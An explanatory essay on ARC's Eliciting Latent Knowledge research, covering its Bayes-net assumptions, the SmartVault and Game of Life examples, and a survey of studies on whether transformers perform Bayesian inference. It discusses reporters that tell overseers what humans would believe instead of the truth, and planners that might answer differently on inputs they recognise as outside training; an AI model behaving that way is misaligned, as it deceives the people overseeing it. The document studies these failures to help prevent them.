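ARC doesn't claim that trained networks, or people, reason by inference in a Bayes net. Christiano and colleagues expect that a real predictor may use rough shortcuts, different models for different situations, deduction, learning while it runs, and algorithms nobody has thought of. Yet in nearly all of their arguments they assume that both the AI and the people use Bayes nets, so they need a reason to think their conclusions also apply to minds that reason in messier ways.

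### ARC's defence

The main defence comes from ARC's worst-case method. ARC wants a training strategy that produces an honest reporter whatever the predictor turns out to be like. Write H(S, m) for "strategy S produces an honest reporter for predictor m". Then ARC is looking for an S such that

H(S, m) holds for every possible m.

A predictor that reasons with a Bayes net is logically consistent and physically possible, so S has to work for it, however unlikely such a predictor is. But a strategy that works for every Bayes-net predictor may still fail for other kinds.

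ARC wants such a strong guarantee because it fears that a method could work on AIs of roughly human ability but fail soon afterwards, with little warning and little time to find another. Christiano gives further, practical reasons in an earlier post, *My research methodology*. Thinking of one way a method could fail takes less time than finding out how it behaves in practice, and simple cases are easier to reason about. He put the chance of finding an alignment strategy with no plausible story of failure at 25 to 50%.

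Requiring only that a failure story be possible still rules some stories out. Christiano tests a story by adding detail until it contradicts something he knows or he is satisfied that it could happen. One of his stories, in which an AI predicts people by simulating the atoms they are made of, turned out to be inconsistent because the AI's own computer is part of the world it would have to simulate. But the story was easy to repair. The AI could use a rougher model that is still lower-level than ours, or simply alien, and the same problem would come back.

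ARC also argues that the Bayes net is partly realistic. Christiano expects powerful networks to take steps that resemble logical deduction, Bayesian updating and modelling physics, among many other things. If he is right, a solution will have to deal with the difficulties of the Bayes-net case as well as others. Unlike the worst-case argument, this claim is about actual networks, so experiments could show that it is wrong.

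Messiness also seems unlikely to make honesty easier. Christiano had not seen any alignment proposal that works *because* the model is complicated. A bigger, messier network is more likely to have some part that people can understand, such as a neuron with a clear meaning, but less likely to be understandable throughout. One understandable part may not help the SmartVault's owners, because they can't choose which part holds the information about tampering.

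Christiano and colleagues add that it would be strange for a method to work on realistic predictors but fail on a simple Bayes net. This seems less strange if the method relies on a property that real networks happen to have. For example, linear probes recovered the truth from "quirky" models because those models stored it in a form that a very simple probe could read. A Bayes-net predictor doesn't have to store the truth that way, so such a method might be useful for years and still fail ARC's test.

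ARC concedes that messiness could delay the problem. In its caricature, a method works as long as the predictor's Bayes net has fewer than 10⁹ parameters. With a realistic, messy AI, the same method might keep working until the AI had 10¹² parameters, because most of them would not belong to a single unified model of the world. The figures are illustrative, but a thousandfold difference in size would matter a great deal to a developer deciding whether a method is safe to use now.

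Finally, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) says it tried other simple cases and met similar counterexamples. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which announced the 2022 contest, describes the Bayes net as "just one test case" and mentions deduction from premises that a neural network generates. Suppose a predictor stores, in its own internal language, the sentences "the thief cuts the cable" and "if someone cuts the cable, the camera repeats its last picture", and deduces that the screen will show a diamond. A direct translator has to learn what that language means, whereas a human simulator only has to understand the sentence about the screen and can then reason as a person would. ARC worked through only the Bayes-net version in detail, so it is hard to judge how closely other cases match it in general.

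### Would gradient descent ever find a Bayes net?

A reader of ARC's report objected that researchers rarely use gradient descent to learn Bayes nets, and that it seems poorly suited to learning which nodes connect. Gradient descent makes small changes to continuous quantities, but an arrow is either in the graph or not. There are also very many possible graphs, with about 4 × 10¹⁸ loop-free ones for ten nodes.

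ARC replied that it imagines an ordinary opaque network that learns to predict, and whose computation happens to carry out or approximate inference in some model, rather than anyone training a Bayes net directly. The network's weights can change smoothly, even though the graph that describes their effect changes only in discrete steps.

This answers the objection, but it raises the question of which graph is the right description. Different graphs can give the same probabilities. With two variables, for instance,

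P(A) · P(B | A) = P(B) · P(A | B)

so an arrow from A to B fits any data as well as an arrow from B to A. Hidden variables leave even more freedom, since one description may include a node for tampering while another makes the same predictions without one. The direct translator reads particular nodes, so it isn't enough for the network to behave *as if* it used a Bayes net. Something in its activations has to correspond to those nodes.

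### The dispute over the human Bayes net

Another reader asked why modeling *people* as Bayes nets was reasonable, since the report defends only the AI's net in detail. Ajeya Cotra replied that she saw this as an extension of the worst-case assumption, because beings who reasoned this way could exist and we wouldn't want alignment to fail for them. She also saw no obvious way for a messier picture of human reasoning to make the problem easier.

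If minds messier than a Bayes net could make the problem harder, then the Bayes net isn't the worst case, and a method that works for a Bayes net may still fail for real people.

Cotra answered that the builder in ARC's game can't dismiss a counterexample as unrealistic, because the strategy has to work in every case. But the builder can focus on Bayes nets for now, because the breaker chose that case. If the builder solves it, the breaker can propose a messier mind, and they continue until nobody can think of another counterexample.

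Mark Xu said ARC chose the human Bayes net because it gives a good sense of what a solution should look like. He knew of no concrete model of human reasoning to which the arguments didn't extend, and offered to restate any step that seemed to depend on the net. Christiano thought it very plausible that a method that worked for people who reason with Bayes nets would fail for other people, in which case ARC would next look for a method that worked for those others. He also guessed that if the problem is impossible, it is most likely impossible even for people who reason with Bayes nets.

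The reader was right that the Bayes net isn't the worst case, and the replies effectively accept this but defend starting with it. Starting there is reasonable as long as ARC is only ruling methods out, but if a method worked on the Bayes net, we would need to do more work before that result told us anything about real people.

Christiano also made a point that is in tension with Cotra's first reply. He thought it even more likely that a builder would exploit some human ability that a Bayes net leaves out. He said several of ARC's own ideas do this, such as having people run experiments or judge whether a whole set of probabilities is plausible. In that case, a messier picture of people *would* make the problem easier.

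There is also less reason to assume the worst about people than about AI. ARC uses the worst-case method mainly because nobody knows what future AIs will be like. People will change much less, and psychologists can study them now, so relying on a well-established fact about human thinking is less risky for a builder than relying on a fact about today's networks.

### The Game of Life, worked through

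The Game of Life, ARC's counterexample to penalising complicated reporters, also shows what the two reporters do in a world simple enough to specify completely. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are, and all other cells are dead at the next step. The history of the grid is therefore a Bayes net with one node for each cell at each step. After the first step, each node's nine parents are the same cell and its eight neighbours one step earlier.

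In the version by Christiano and colleagues, people see only a count of live cells for each square of 1,000 by 1,000, and they explain these counts with a short list of objects. Four of the entries are:

| Object | Live cells | Behaviour | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Varies | Grows and shrinks at random | Two objects collide |
| Stable | Varies | Stays still | Active turns into it on 10% of steps |
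| A | 4 | Stays still | Active decays into it on 5% of steps |
| D | 5 | Moves diagonally | Active emits it on 2% of steps |

D is the object that Life enthusiasts call a glider. "Active" and "Stable" are catch-all terms for things people don't understand.

The predictor starts with a probability for every history h of the grid that obeys the rules. It discards the histories that disagree with the counts so far, rescales the rest so that they add up to 1, and reads the future counts from what remains. (No computer could do this by brute force, since a single square has 2^1,000,000 possible starting arrangements.) Every question asks how likely it is that a certain object is in a certain place at a certain time. The two reporters answer:

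- Direct translator: the sum of P(h) over all histories in which the object's exact pattern of cells is there at that time.
- Human simulator: the sum of P(h) × P_person(object | the counts in h) over all histories.

Suppose A is a solid two-by-two block of cells. Two objects collide, and after some turbulence the cell count in the square settles at four. People know that Active decays into A on 5% of steps and becomes Stable on 10%. If they think that one Stable object in ten has four cells, then Active becomes a four-cell Stable object on 1% of steps. They conclude that the chance of an A is 5 / (5 + 1), or about 83%.

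The predictor uses the exact rules. Suppose the only histories that fit the earlier counts end in a "tub", four live cells around a dead one. A tub also stays still, so the count will remain at four and nothing will correct the people's mistake unless another object hits the tub. The direct translator gives a 0% probability that there is an A in the square, and the human simulator gives 83%. But when a lone glider crosses an empty region, both reporters identify it as a glider, so training on easy cases like this would not distinguish them.

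Larger objects favour the human simulator, because the translator has to store their patterns. A pattern that fills a box of n cells takes n bits if it has no shorter description. Five objects in boxes of 100 cells take 500 bits, which is probably less than the people's whole table of objects and behaviours. If each box has a million cells instead, the patterns take 5 million bits, while the table hardly grows.

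The same is true of computing time. The translator has to compare every cell of the pattern with the grid, so its computing time grows in proportion to the pattern's size. ARC assumes that people who reason about larger objects would also see the world in larger squares, so the time needed to simulate their reasoning grows more slowly.

The calculation assumes that large patterns have no short description. Many large patterns in Life consist of repeated small parts, so a translator could store one part and a rule for repeating it. ARC only needs some worlds where this doesn't work, but which way the comparison goes in the real world is an open question.

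### Concepts that don't fit into a net

The Game of Life illustrates an ontology mismatch in which the AI uses smaller-scale concepts than we do. Christiano and colleagues give real-world parallels in which people think about solid objects while an AI thinks about atoms, or physicists use the standard model while an AI thinks in terms of vibrating strings. They find such examples useful but don't consider them likely. They also suspect these cases would be relatively easy, because scientists are good at working out how new structures give rise to familiar ones.

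An AI might instead use concepts at a higher level than ours, like the alien sociology that makes no reference to individual beliefs. ARC worries most about concepts that are neither higher- nor lower-level versions of ours. For example, an AI's beliefs about the world might be mixed with its rules of thumb about how to think, or it might reason directly from many correlations that have no hierarchy. Christiano and colleagues point to language models, in which researchers could recognise some structures but could not recognise many others. They also consider it plausible that AIs will think mostly in familiar concepts.

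ARC's most precise example illustrates a kind of mismatch that ARC doesn't expect. But the kind it fears most is hard to draw as a graph. If an AI has nothing resembling nodes for "diamond" or "camera", it isn't clear what a translator should read.

ARC can judge some answers without matching nodes. Suppose an AI describes the world as constantly changing fields, and someone asks it whether this is the chair they sat on a minute ago. The AI may have no concept of an object that lasts for a minute. ARC still wants it to answer "yes", because to the person, the chair looks the same because it is the same chair. If someone had secretly swapped it for an identical one, that explanation would be plainly false. The test is whether the ordinary explanation of what people see is the real one, and one can apply it even to an AI with very strange concepts.

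People's concepts can also fail to match the world. In another of ARC's examples, people believe that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, while the AI has learned about viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, ARC would like the reporter to answer that there was miasma, because something real causes the pattern of illness that people attribute to it. If someone poisoned the guests, the reporter should answer that there was none. ARC regards such cases as a matter for philosophy and wouldn't use one as a counterexample.

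Friedl and colleagues set ontology mismatch aside in their theorems, but they ask what an honest answer would mean when the AI's model contains nothing that corresponds to the question.

### Predictors that train models or make plans

A predictor might also train models of its own. Once it has worked out which objects are in the vault, it could fit a small model to simulate how they interact, because this is faster than reasoning about them from scratch. Christiano and colleagues call this learned learning. Even if the small model is a Bayes net, its nodes may be different for every video, so the reporter can't learn one fixed way to translate them. It would have to train a small "inner" reporter each time, and the obvious way is to reward it for the answers a person would give. The inner reporter could then become a human simulator, even if the outer one had learned to translate everything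 else.

Planning causes similar trouble. A predictor might have some scratch paper and an inner model of the world that it uses to decide which calculations to write down. Some of its knowledge would be in the inner model, but more may arise in the calculations, which could use an algorithm nothing like a Bayes net or even run a new AI that the predictor has designed. ARC would then have to solve a smaller version of the original problem for the inner model and another for the calculations.

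ARC tentatively suggested helping people find the inner learner, so that they can apply the same honesty training to it. It also suggested requiring evidence that an answer is good, for example that it comes from the fastest function that also answers the training questions well. A third option is to do nothing special and hope that the outer solution carries over. ARC was sceptical of this for planners, because a capable planner could probably recognise an input that would never occur in training, and might then answer differently.

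In 2021, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) was unsure whether translating between models made up 50% of the remaining difficulty or only 5%. ARC advised contestants not to worry at first about predictors that had learned something more complicated than inference, but warned them to consider whether their own training schemes would encourage a model to start planning.

### Which conclusions need the Bayes net

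The ambiguity in training doesn't depend on the Bayes net. It arises whenever people's answers are correct throughout training and wrong elsewhere, as long as a reporter can compute what people would answer. Friedl and colleagues represent an agent's beliefs as a causal model because they need those beliefs to define honesty, but whether an answer is *true* depends only on the world. So training may produce a reporter that repeats people's mistakes even if the AI doesn't reason like a Bayes net.

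The claim that the predictor knows better is harder to defend without a Bayes net. In a Bayes-net predictor, any tampering that the forecast relies on must show up in the node probabilities. A messier predictor might have learned only that the picture stops changing after certain memory accesses, without representing where the diamond is. Then there may be no hidden fact about the diamond for a reporter to reveal. ARC's list of signs that a model knows something doesn't mention Bayes nets, so researchers can look for those signs in any network, but they can't assume they will find them.

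The claim that a direct translator exists is in a similar position. Christiano and colleagues reason that the predictor's model and the person's model both make good predictions because their parts correspond to reality. A translator would use this to go from the predictor's model to reality, and from there to the person's concepts. This could work for many kinds of model, but only if their parts correspond to something, which they may not when the mismatch between the two models is messiest.

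The comparisons between the resources needed to translate and those needed to simulate a person carry over least well. They depend on the sizes of two particular models and on how compactly one can describe the link between them. ARC thinks translation may already be complicated for existing networks because their inner workings look so complex, but the Game of Life can't show whether it is.

Some proposed solutions also depend on the kind of predictor. In the Game of Life, a small region of the grid is enough to answer many questions, so one could restrict the reporter to a small, fixed set of the predictor's activations. The Alignment Research Center points out that this fails for a predictor that stores a list of sentences, because a fact could be anywhere on the list.

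Another prize-winning proposal, by Abram Demski, tests a reporter with hypothetical changes to the predictor's state. The tester makes the smallest change that turns the reporter's answer from, say, "the camera works" to "the camera is broken", recomputes everything that depends on the changed part, and asks the reporter further questions. In a Bayes net, the arrows show what to recompute. ARC notes that the proposal makes most sense for a predictor that literally uses a Bayes net, although people can try to extend it to other models.

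Later work by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) analyses the neural network directly, so it doesn't need to assume that the network contains a Bayes net. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe, and to train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. Researchers usually make this kind of estimate by running the network on many random inputs and averaging the results. ARC is looking for methods that do at least as well by analysing the network's structure. It has one that works directly from the weights of multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of neural network.

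## How closely do trained networks follow Bayesian inference?

ARC uses the Bayes net as a simple test case, so its argument doesn't depend on real networks containing one. But anyone who wants to read a particular model's beliefs needs to know how that model works. When researchers call a network "Bayesian", they may mean any of these:

- its outputs match the predictions of Bayesian inference;
- its activations encode the probabilities that a Bayesian would assign to hidden facts;
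- its computation has the structure of an explicit net, with some parts acting as nodes and the links between them as arrows.

Suppose the SmartVault's predictor gives a 50% chance that the diamond will look safe after a plan with feature X. This is correct in the earlier example, so the output is Bayesian. The activations are Bayesian too only if they encode the 49% probability of tampering. For the network to contain an explicit net, it must also have a part that represents tampering and use that part to work out what the camera will show. A direct translator can't work unless the activations encode the probability of tampering, and ARC's definition of a direct translator also assumes an explicit net.

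### Why training favours Bayesian predictions

Language models learn by minimising cross-entropy, a loss of −log q each time they give probability q to the symbol that actually comes next. Suppose that in some situation the next symbol is a 1 in 70% of cases. A model that gives a 1 the probability q has an average loss of

−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

which is lowest when q is 0.7. A bolder or more cautious forecast does worse.

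Often the right forecast depends on something hidden. Let θ be the bias of a coin, c the flips so far and y the next flip. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, set out the standard proof that the forecast with the lowest average loss is

q(y | c) = ∫ P(y | θ) P(θ | c) dθ

This is the Bayesian answer, which averages the forecasts from each possible bias, weighted by how probable that bias is given the flips. A model trained on flips from many different coins therefore does best if it predicts as a Bayesian would.

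Several researchers have used this idea to explain in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. On this view, the examples are evidence about what the task is, and the model's answer averages over the tasks that remain plausible.

The theorem applies to a model with unlimited data and capacity, and a real network may fall well short of that. It also doesn't determine how a network should compute its forecast. If every value of a coin's bias is equally likely at first, the Bayesian forecast after h heads in n flips is (h + 1) / (n + 2). A network that counts heads and calculates this fraction has the same loss as one that works through each possible bias in turn. Training on prediction error alone doesn't favor either, so Bayesian outputs are weak evidence about whether the network contains an explicit Bayes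 net.

### A belief update by hand

A coin's bias is fixed, but a predictor usually has to track things that change. One example is a machine with two hidden states, A and B. At each step it emits a 1 or a 0, then stays in the same state with probability 0.9 or switches to the other. State A emits a 1 with probability 0.8, and state B does so with probability 0.3. This is a hidden Markov model, a Bayes net with a chain of nodes for the hidden states and one more node for each symbol.

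An observer who starts out undecided sees a 1. The probability that the machine was in state A is now

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 0.727

The machine may then switch, so the probability that it is in A for the next step is

0.727 × 0.9 + 0.273 × 0.1 ≈ 0.682

Next the observer sees a 0, which A emits with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.7:

(0.682 × 0.2) / (0.682 × 0.2 + 0.318 × 0.7) ≈ 0.380

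If the 0 had come first and the 1 second, the probability would be 0.506, because the latest symbol is stronger evidence about the machine's present state. In either case, the observer can now forget the symbols and keep only the latest probability, because the rest of the history would not improve any forecast.

### Beliefs as a pattern in the activations

A network that predicts such a machine's output well needs something equivalent to this probability. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for it in a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They trained the transformer on sequences from a machine with three hidden states and three symbols.

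With two states, a belief is a point on a line from 0 to 1, and the observer above moves from 0.5 to 0.727, then 0.682, then 0.380. With three states, a belief is a point in a triangle where each corner stands for certainty about one state. Each new symbol moves the point according to Bayes' rule. For the machine in this experiment, the points that an ideal observer can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

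Shai and colleagues recorded the network's 64 last-layer activations for every possible input and fitted a linear map from these to the ideal observer's belief. The map's outputs formed the fractal, and they still did when the map was fitted on 20% of the data and applied to the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs so that each input had the wrong one, the map sent every input to the middle of the triangle, so fitting a map doesn't produce the fractal on its own. The fractal also emerged gradually as the network trained.

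In another experiment, the machine emitted two random bits and then a third that depended on whether the first two were the same. An observer of this machine can hold 36 different beliefs, many of which give the same forecast for the next symbol but different forecasts for later ones. The network was trained only to predict the next symbol, but its activations distinguished these beliefs. The distances between beliefs in its activations closely matched the true distances (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), but they matched the distances between next-symbol forecasts much less well (R² = 0.31). No single layer contained the whole pattern, so Shai and colleagues had to combine all the layers to find it.

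The network keeps these distinctions because a difference that doesn't matter now may affect a later forecast. This is encouraging for eliciting latent knowledge. If the vault's camera will show the same picture for an hour whether or not the diamond is there, but will then show whether it is gone, keeping track of the theft during that hour helps the predictor forecast the later images. It doesn't help if the theft will never affect anything the camera shows.

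The machines in these experiments had only three to five hidden states. A machine that produced natural language would need far more states than a network has activations, so the network would have to compress its beliefs, and nobody knows what it would discard. The beliefs also don't have to be this easy to read from a network's activations. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the two-bit task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly.

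Even a perfect fractal wouldn't show that the network contains an explicit Bayes net. Infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same sequences, and the analysis uses the smallest, whose states needn't be the ones a person would use to describe the machine. Shai and colleagues add that they did not test whether the network uses anything like Bayes' rule to get from one belief to the next.

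### How attention limits the update

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) studied that question with the same family of three-state machines in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*. Each Bayesian update starts from the result of the previous one, but a transformer processes all the positions in its input at once. Within one layer, an attention head can only add together information from each earlier position.

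Piotrowski and colleagues found that attention makes the best of this by starting from the prior and adding a separate correction for each symbol:

P(state) + ∑ [P(state | symbol i) − P(state)]

Each correction ignores all the other symbols, and shrinks by a fixed proportion with every step into the past. For the two-state machine above, it shrinks to 80% of its size at each step. A 1 seen just now adds 0.227 to the probability of state A, a 1 seen one step ago adds 0.182, and a 0 seen just now subtracts 0.278. The sum is sometimes close to the right answer and sometimes not a probability at all:

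| Symbols seen | Bayes' rule | Sum of separate corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.727 | 0.727 |
| 1, 0 | 0.380 | 0.404 |
| 1, 1 | 0.851 | 0.909 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.905 | 1.055 |

In the trained transformers, the activations just after attention formed the pattern that this formula predicts, a different fractal from the ideal observer's. The match was closest when the symbols were moderately informative about the hidden state. A multilayer perceptron then processed each position separately and changed the pattern into nearly the ideal observer's.

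The formula also predicted when the network would need a second attention head. If the machine is less likely to stay in a state than to move to either of the others, the effect of a past symbol alternates between positive and negative as the symbol gets further back. Attention weights can't be negative, so one head can't produce this alternation. As predicted, networks with one head did worse on such machines, and adding a second head solved the problem.

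These networks end up with roughly the right beliefs, but they don't pass a belief along the chain of hidden states, as the textbook calculation does. That chain doesn't appear inside the network, and a reporter that read the activations halfway through might find "probabilities" above 1.

### Bayesian wind tunnels

Agarwal and colleagues measured how closely small networks can match Bayesian predictions. They call their tests Bayesian wind tunnels because each is an artificial setting with an exactly known right answer and too many possible cases for a network to memorise.

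In one test, a secret code pairs each of 20 inputs with a different one of 20 outputs, which allows about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible codes. The network receives the pairs one at a time. After k pairs, the Bayesian forecast for the next output gives equal probability to each of the 20 − k that remain. A transformer with 2.7 million parameters, tiny by modern standards, matched the uncertainty of the Bayesian forecast to within 0.003 bits on average.

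In another test, every sequence came from a new hidden Markov model with five states, and the network received that model's probabilities at the start. Its average error was less than 0.0001 bits on sequences as long as those used in training, and about 0.03 bits on sequences two and a half times as long. A multilayer perceptron of the same size was off by about 0.4 bits. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads its input one symbol at a time, did well on the codes but about as badly as the perceptron on the hidden Markov models. How close a network comes to Bayesian inference therefore depends on its architecture as well as its training.

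This is strong evidence that small transformers can produce Bayesian outputs, and Agarwal and colleagues say their claim is about the function from inputs to outputs. That matters because, in the code test, a network can make the correct forecast by ruling out the outputs already seen and giving the rest equal probability, without weighing trillions of codes.

Matching the Bayesian answer in training doesn't guarantee that a network has learned a general procedure either. Agarwal and colleagues trained another transformer with attention switched off in its top two layers. On hidden Markov models, it was off by less than 0.002 bits at the training length, 0.56 bits at one and a half times that length, and 1.79 bits at two and a half times. For scale, the most uncertain forecast possible has an entropy of about 2.3 bits. Testing only at the training length would have suggested that the network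 followed Bayesian inference closely.

A follow-up, *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (2025), reports similar patterns in the activations of full-sized language models. As examples accumulated in the prompt, the models' uncertainty correlated with the Bayesian answer at 0.65 to 0.80. This match is much looser than in the small networks, and a model could reach these correlations while being consistently too confident.

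### Testing language models for coherence

For most questions people ask language models, nobody can calculate the correct Bayesian answer. Researchers can still check whether a model's probabilities are consistent with one another, as a Bayesian's would be.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested what they call the martingale property. Suppose you flip a coin once and get heads. If you began by considering every bias equally likely, your forecast for another head is 2/3. Now imagine the next flip. With probability 2/3 it is heads and your forecast rises to 3/4, and with probability 1/3 it is tails and your forecast falls to 1/2. The average is

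2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3

which is where you started. Flips that you only imagine can't teach you anything about the coin, so on average they shouldn't change your forecast. In general, for data Z₁, …, Zₙ and every k, the property requires

P(Zₙ₊₁ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ) = P(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ)

Falck and colleagues gave language models 50 coin flips, had them generate more, and checked whether their forecasts drifted. When the models generated 25 flips, most stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, though GPT-4 often did not. When they generated 100, more drifted. Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed with numbers drawn from a bell curve, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on a task about patients' symptoms and diseases. Some models' uncertainty also shrank too slowly as they received more data. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

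Long series are a harsh test because each additional flip is another chance for an error. If each generated flip has a 1% chance of being wrong, a series of 100 has a 63% chance of containing at least one error. Falck and colleagues therefore mostly used short series.

The results also don't rule out Bayesian inference from different assumptions. They show only that the models didn't treat the coin flips as a Bayesian would who knew the flips were independent. The property holds for data whose order doesn't matter, and a perfect Bayesian who believed that the order did matter would fail the test. For example, after seeing a 1, the observer of the two-state machine gives the next symbol a 64.1% chance of being a 1, but gives the symbol after that only 62.3%, because the machine may have switched by then. Similarly, a language model trained on many lists of "random" numbers that people made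 up might reasonably give some probability to a pattern in a prompt's list of coin flips.

### When the order of the examples matters

A Bayesian who knows that the examples in a prompt are independent will give the same answer whatever order they come in, but language models often change their answers when the order changes. *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025) traces much of this sensitivity to positional encoding, the signal that gives a transformer each item's position in the input.

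However, they also found that the models' predictions were closer to Bayesian ones than to those made by treating the observed frequencies as the true probabilities. After three heads in three flips, this simpler rule gives a 100% chance of another head, whereas a Bayesian who initially thought every bias of the coin equally likely gives 80%. The models' advantage over the simpler rule was greatest with few examples, where the two methods differ most. So a model may be roughly Bayesian and still make errors that depend on the order of its examples.

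Some failures are harder to reconcile with any approximation to Bayes. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026) describes a test in which models sort pictures into four categories after seeing some labelled examples. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 88% of the time with no examples, but only 12% of the time with a handful of correct ones, and its accuracy only partly recovered with more. Relevant evidence should improve a Bayesian's forecasts on average, but here it made them far worse. When the researchers replaced the category names with arbitrary labels, the model did learn the labels from the examples. The other three commercial models in the test did not collapse on the ordinary labels, so this isn't a general property of large models.

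### Training models to be more coherent

If a model's probabilities are inconsistent with each other, developers can try to train it to make them consistent. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, letting each model see its own earlier answers. Those answers contain no new evidence, so on average they should not change the model's probabilities.

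The probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled, which Kim and colleagues interpret as the model gradually reaching a coherent belief. But a settled belief may still be wrong. On a test of common sense, Llama was right 78% of the time when asked directly, while the option it favoured over a long series of answers was right only 50% of the time. Accuracy returned to 78% when the prompt began with five answers the model had given separately to the plain question.

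Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the models with a penalty for differences between early and late probabilities, using the late ones as the target. This greatly reduced the drift, and accuracy stayed about the same when the prompt included at least one of the model's own answers.

Fine-tuning had a less consistent effect on calibration, meaning whether a model that is 80% confident is right 80% of the time. On the common-sense test, the average gap between Llama's confidence and its accuracy was 0.107 when Llama was asked directly. After fine-tuning, the gap was 0.067 with five earlier answers in the prompt but 0.114 with one. On a set of science questions, it went from 0.125 to 0.085 with five answers and to 0.194 with one. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that coherence is necessary for Bayesian inference but doesn't make probabilities accurate. For example, a model that always puts the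 chance of tampering at 1% is perfectly coherent, however often tampering actually happens.

Another approach is to train language models to imitate the predictions of an ideal Bayesian. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) describes work by Qiu and colleagues, who found that language models didn't update properly on what a user wanted over several rounds of conversation, and who trained models this way. The method works where someone can calculate what the ideal Bayesian would predict. According to *Martingale Score*, methods for making language models more Bayesian often need extra components, such as an external Bayes net, which limits their practical use.

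None of this training favours honest reporters. ARC's human simulator also follows Bayes' rule, so it could pass a coherence test while giving the owners false answers about the diamond.

### Accurate predictions from the wrong concepts

Networks often predict well by combining many rules of thumb, each of which works only in some cases. To add 47 and 38, for example, a network could use one rule to estimate that the answer is in the eighties and another to work out that it ends in 5. It would get 85 without carrying a digit. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Nikankin and colleagues that a language model does arithmetic with such a "bag of heuristics". It also cites similar findings about a model trained on the board game Othello.

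Vafa and colleagues themselves studied planets. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, with the positions of the planets at regular intervals. It predicted the next positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). They then asked whether it had discovered Newton's law of gravity, which says that the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them:

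F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

To find out, Vafa and colleagues trained the network a little further, this time to predict the forces. It predicted them poorly, though the task should have been easy if it already used Newton's law to predict orbits. They then used a program to search for a formula that described the predicted forces in each of five different samples of solar systems. The search produced five different formulas, all of them nonsense. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a planet's mass and not on distance. When they gave a model the true masses, distances and speeds, the same search found Newton's law every time.

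Their results with Othello suggest that networks instead learn enough about the board for the task they are trained on. After seeing the moves of a game, the networks usually predicted a legal next move. When Vafa and colleagues trained one to draw the board, it often got pieces wrong, but its mistaken board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real one. By analogy, the vault's predictor might represent only as much of the room as it needs to predict the next few frames.

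This doesn't necessarily contradict Shai and colleagues' finding that a network keeps information for later predictions. They tested whether they could read the information from the activations, while Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network would rely on it when learning something new. Other researchers have used probes to find the Othello board in a network's activations. But a network can contain a fact without relying on it to learn something new, so a successful probe doesn't show that the fact works like a node in a Bayes net.

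In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the planet result was partly due to how Vafa and colleagues presented the data. They had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given the network a separate symbol for each, so the network had to learn from scratch which intervals were next to each other, and it learned this only roughly. Without an accurate representation of positions, it could hardly have worked out distances or forces.

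Liu and colleagues used simpler simulated orbits and gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers, with a little noise to make it robust. What it learned then depended on how many past positions it could see:

| Positions visible | Force, read from activations | Shape of the ellipse, read from activations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | R² ≈ 0.999 | R² ≈ 0.9 |
| 100 | R² ≈ 0.9 | R² ≈ 0.998 |

The network computed forces, as Newton did, when given two of the planet's positions, but when given 100 it fitted an ellipse to the planet's path and followed the curve, as Kepler did. Fitting an ellipse gave more accurate predictions over long periods because it was less sensitive to noise.

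So a transformer can represent Newton's forces, but more accurate prediction doesn't necessarily bring a network closer to the concepts that people consider fundamental. Forces can be read from the Kepler-like network's activations with an R² of 0.9, which is high by most standards, so someone could easily conclude that the network uses forces to make its predictions when it actually uses ellipses. Even a small change in the number of visible positions may determine which variables a translator has to read.

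### When models write out their reasoning

Most of these experiments concern what a network computes to produce its next symbol. The strongest models now write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and what they write becomes input for the next step. Such a model can write down 0.727, use it to calculate 0.682, and use that to calculate 0.380. This avoids the limit that Piotrowski and colleagues found, because the model no longer has to make all its updates in parallel. A model can also draw up a Bayes net for a problem and write a program to do the inference. Its answers would then be Bayesian even if nothing in its activations resembled a Bayes net.

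A study by He and colleagues examined whether models reason this way when the problem isn't presented as a calculation. It used three kinds of open-ended question: forecasts of real events, arguments from an online debating forum, and decisions about whether a conference should accept a scientific paper. A second language model read the reasoning and estimated, at each stage, how strongly it supported a given conclusion.

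They used a version of the martingale property that avoids the problem with the coin test. Here the question stays the same throughout, and a Bayesian can never expect to become more confident about a fixed question. Anyone who expects that should be more confident already. He and colleagues therefore fitted the equation

change in belief = β₁ × earlier belief + β₀ + error

to many examples. For a Bayesian β₁ should be zero, and a positive value means that the reasoning tends to strengthen whatever the model already believed. If β₁ is 0.1, for example, a model that starts at 80% moves upwards by 6 percentage points more per step, on average, than one that starts at 20%.

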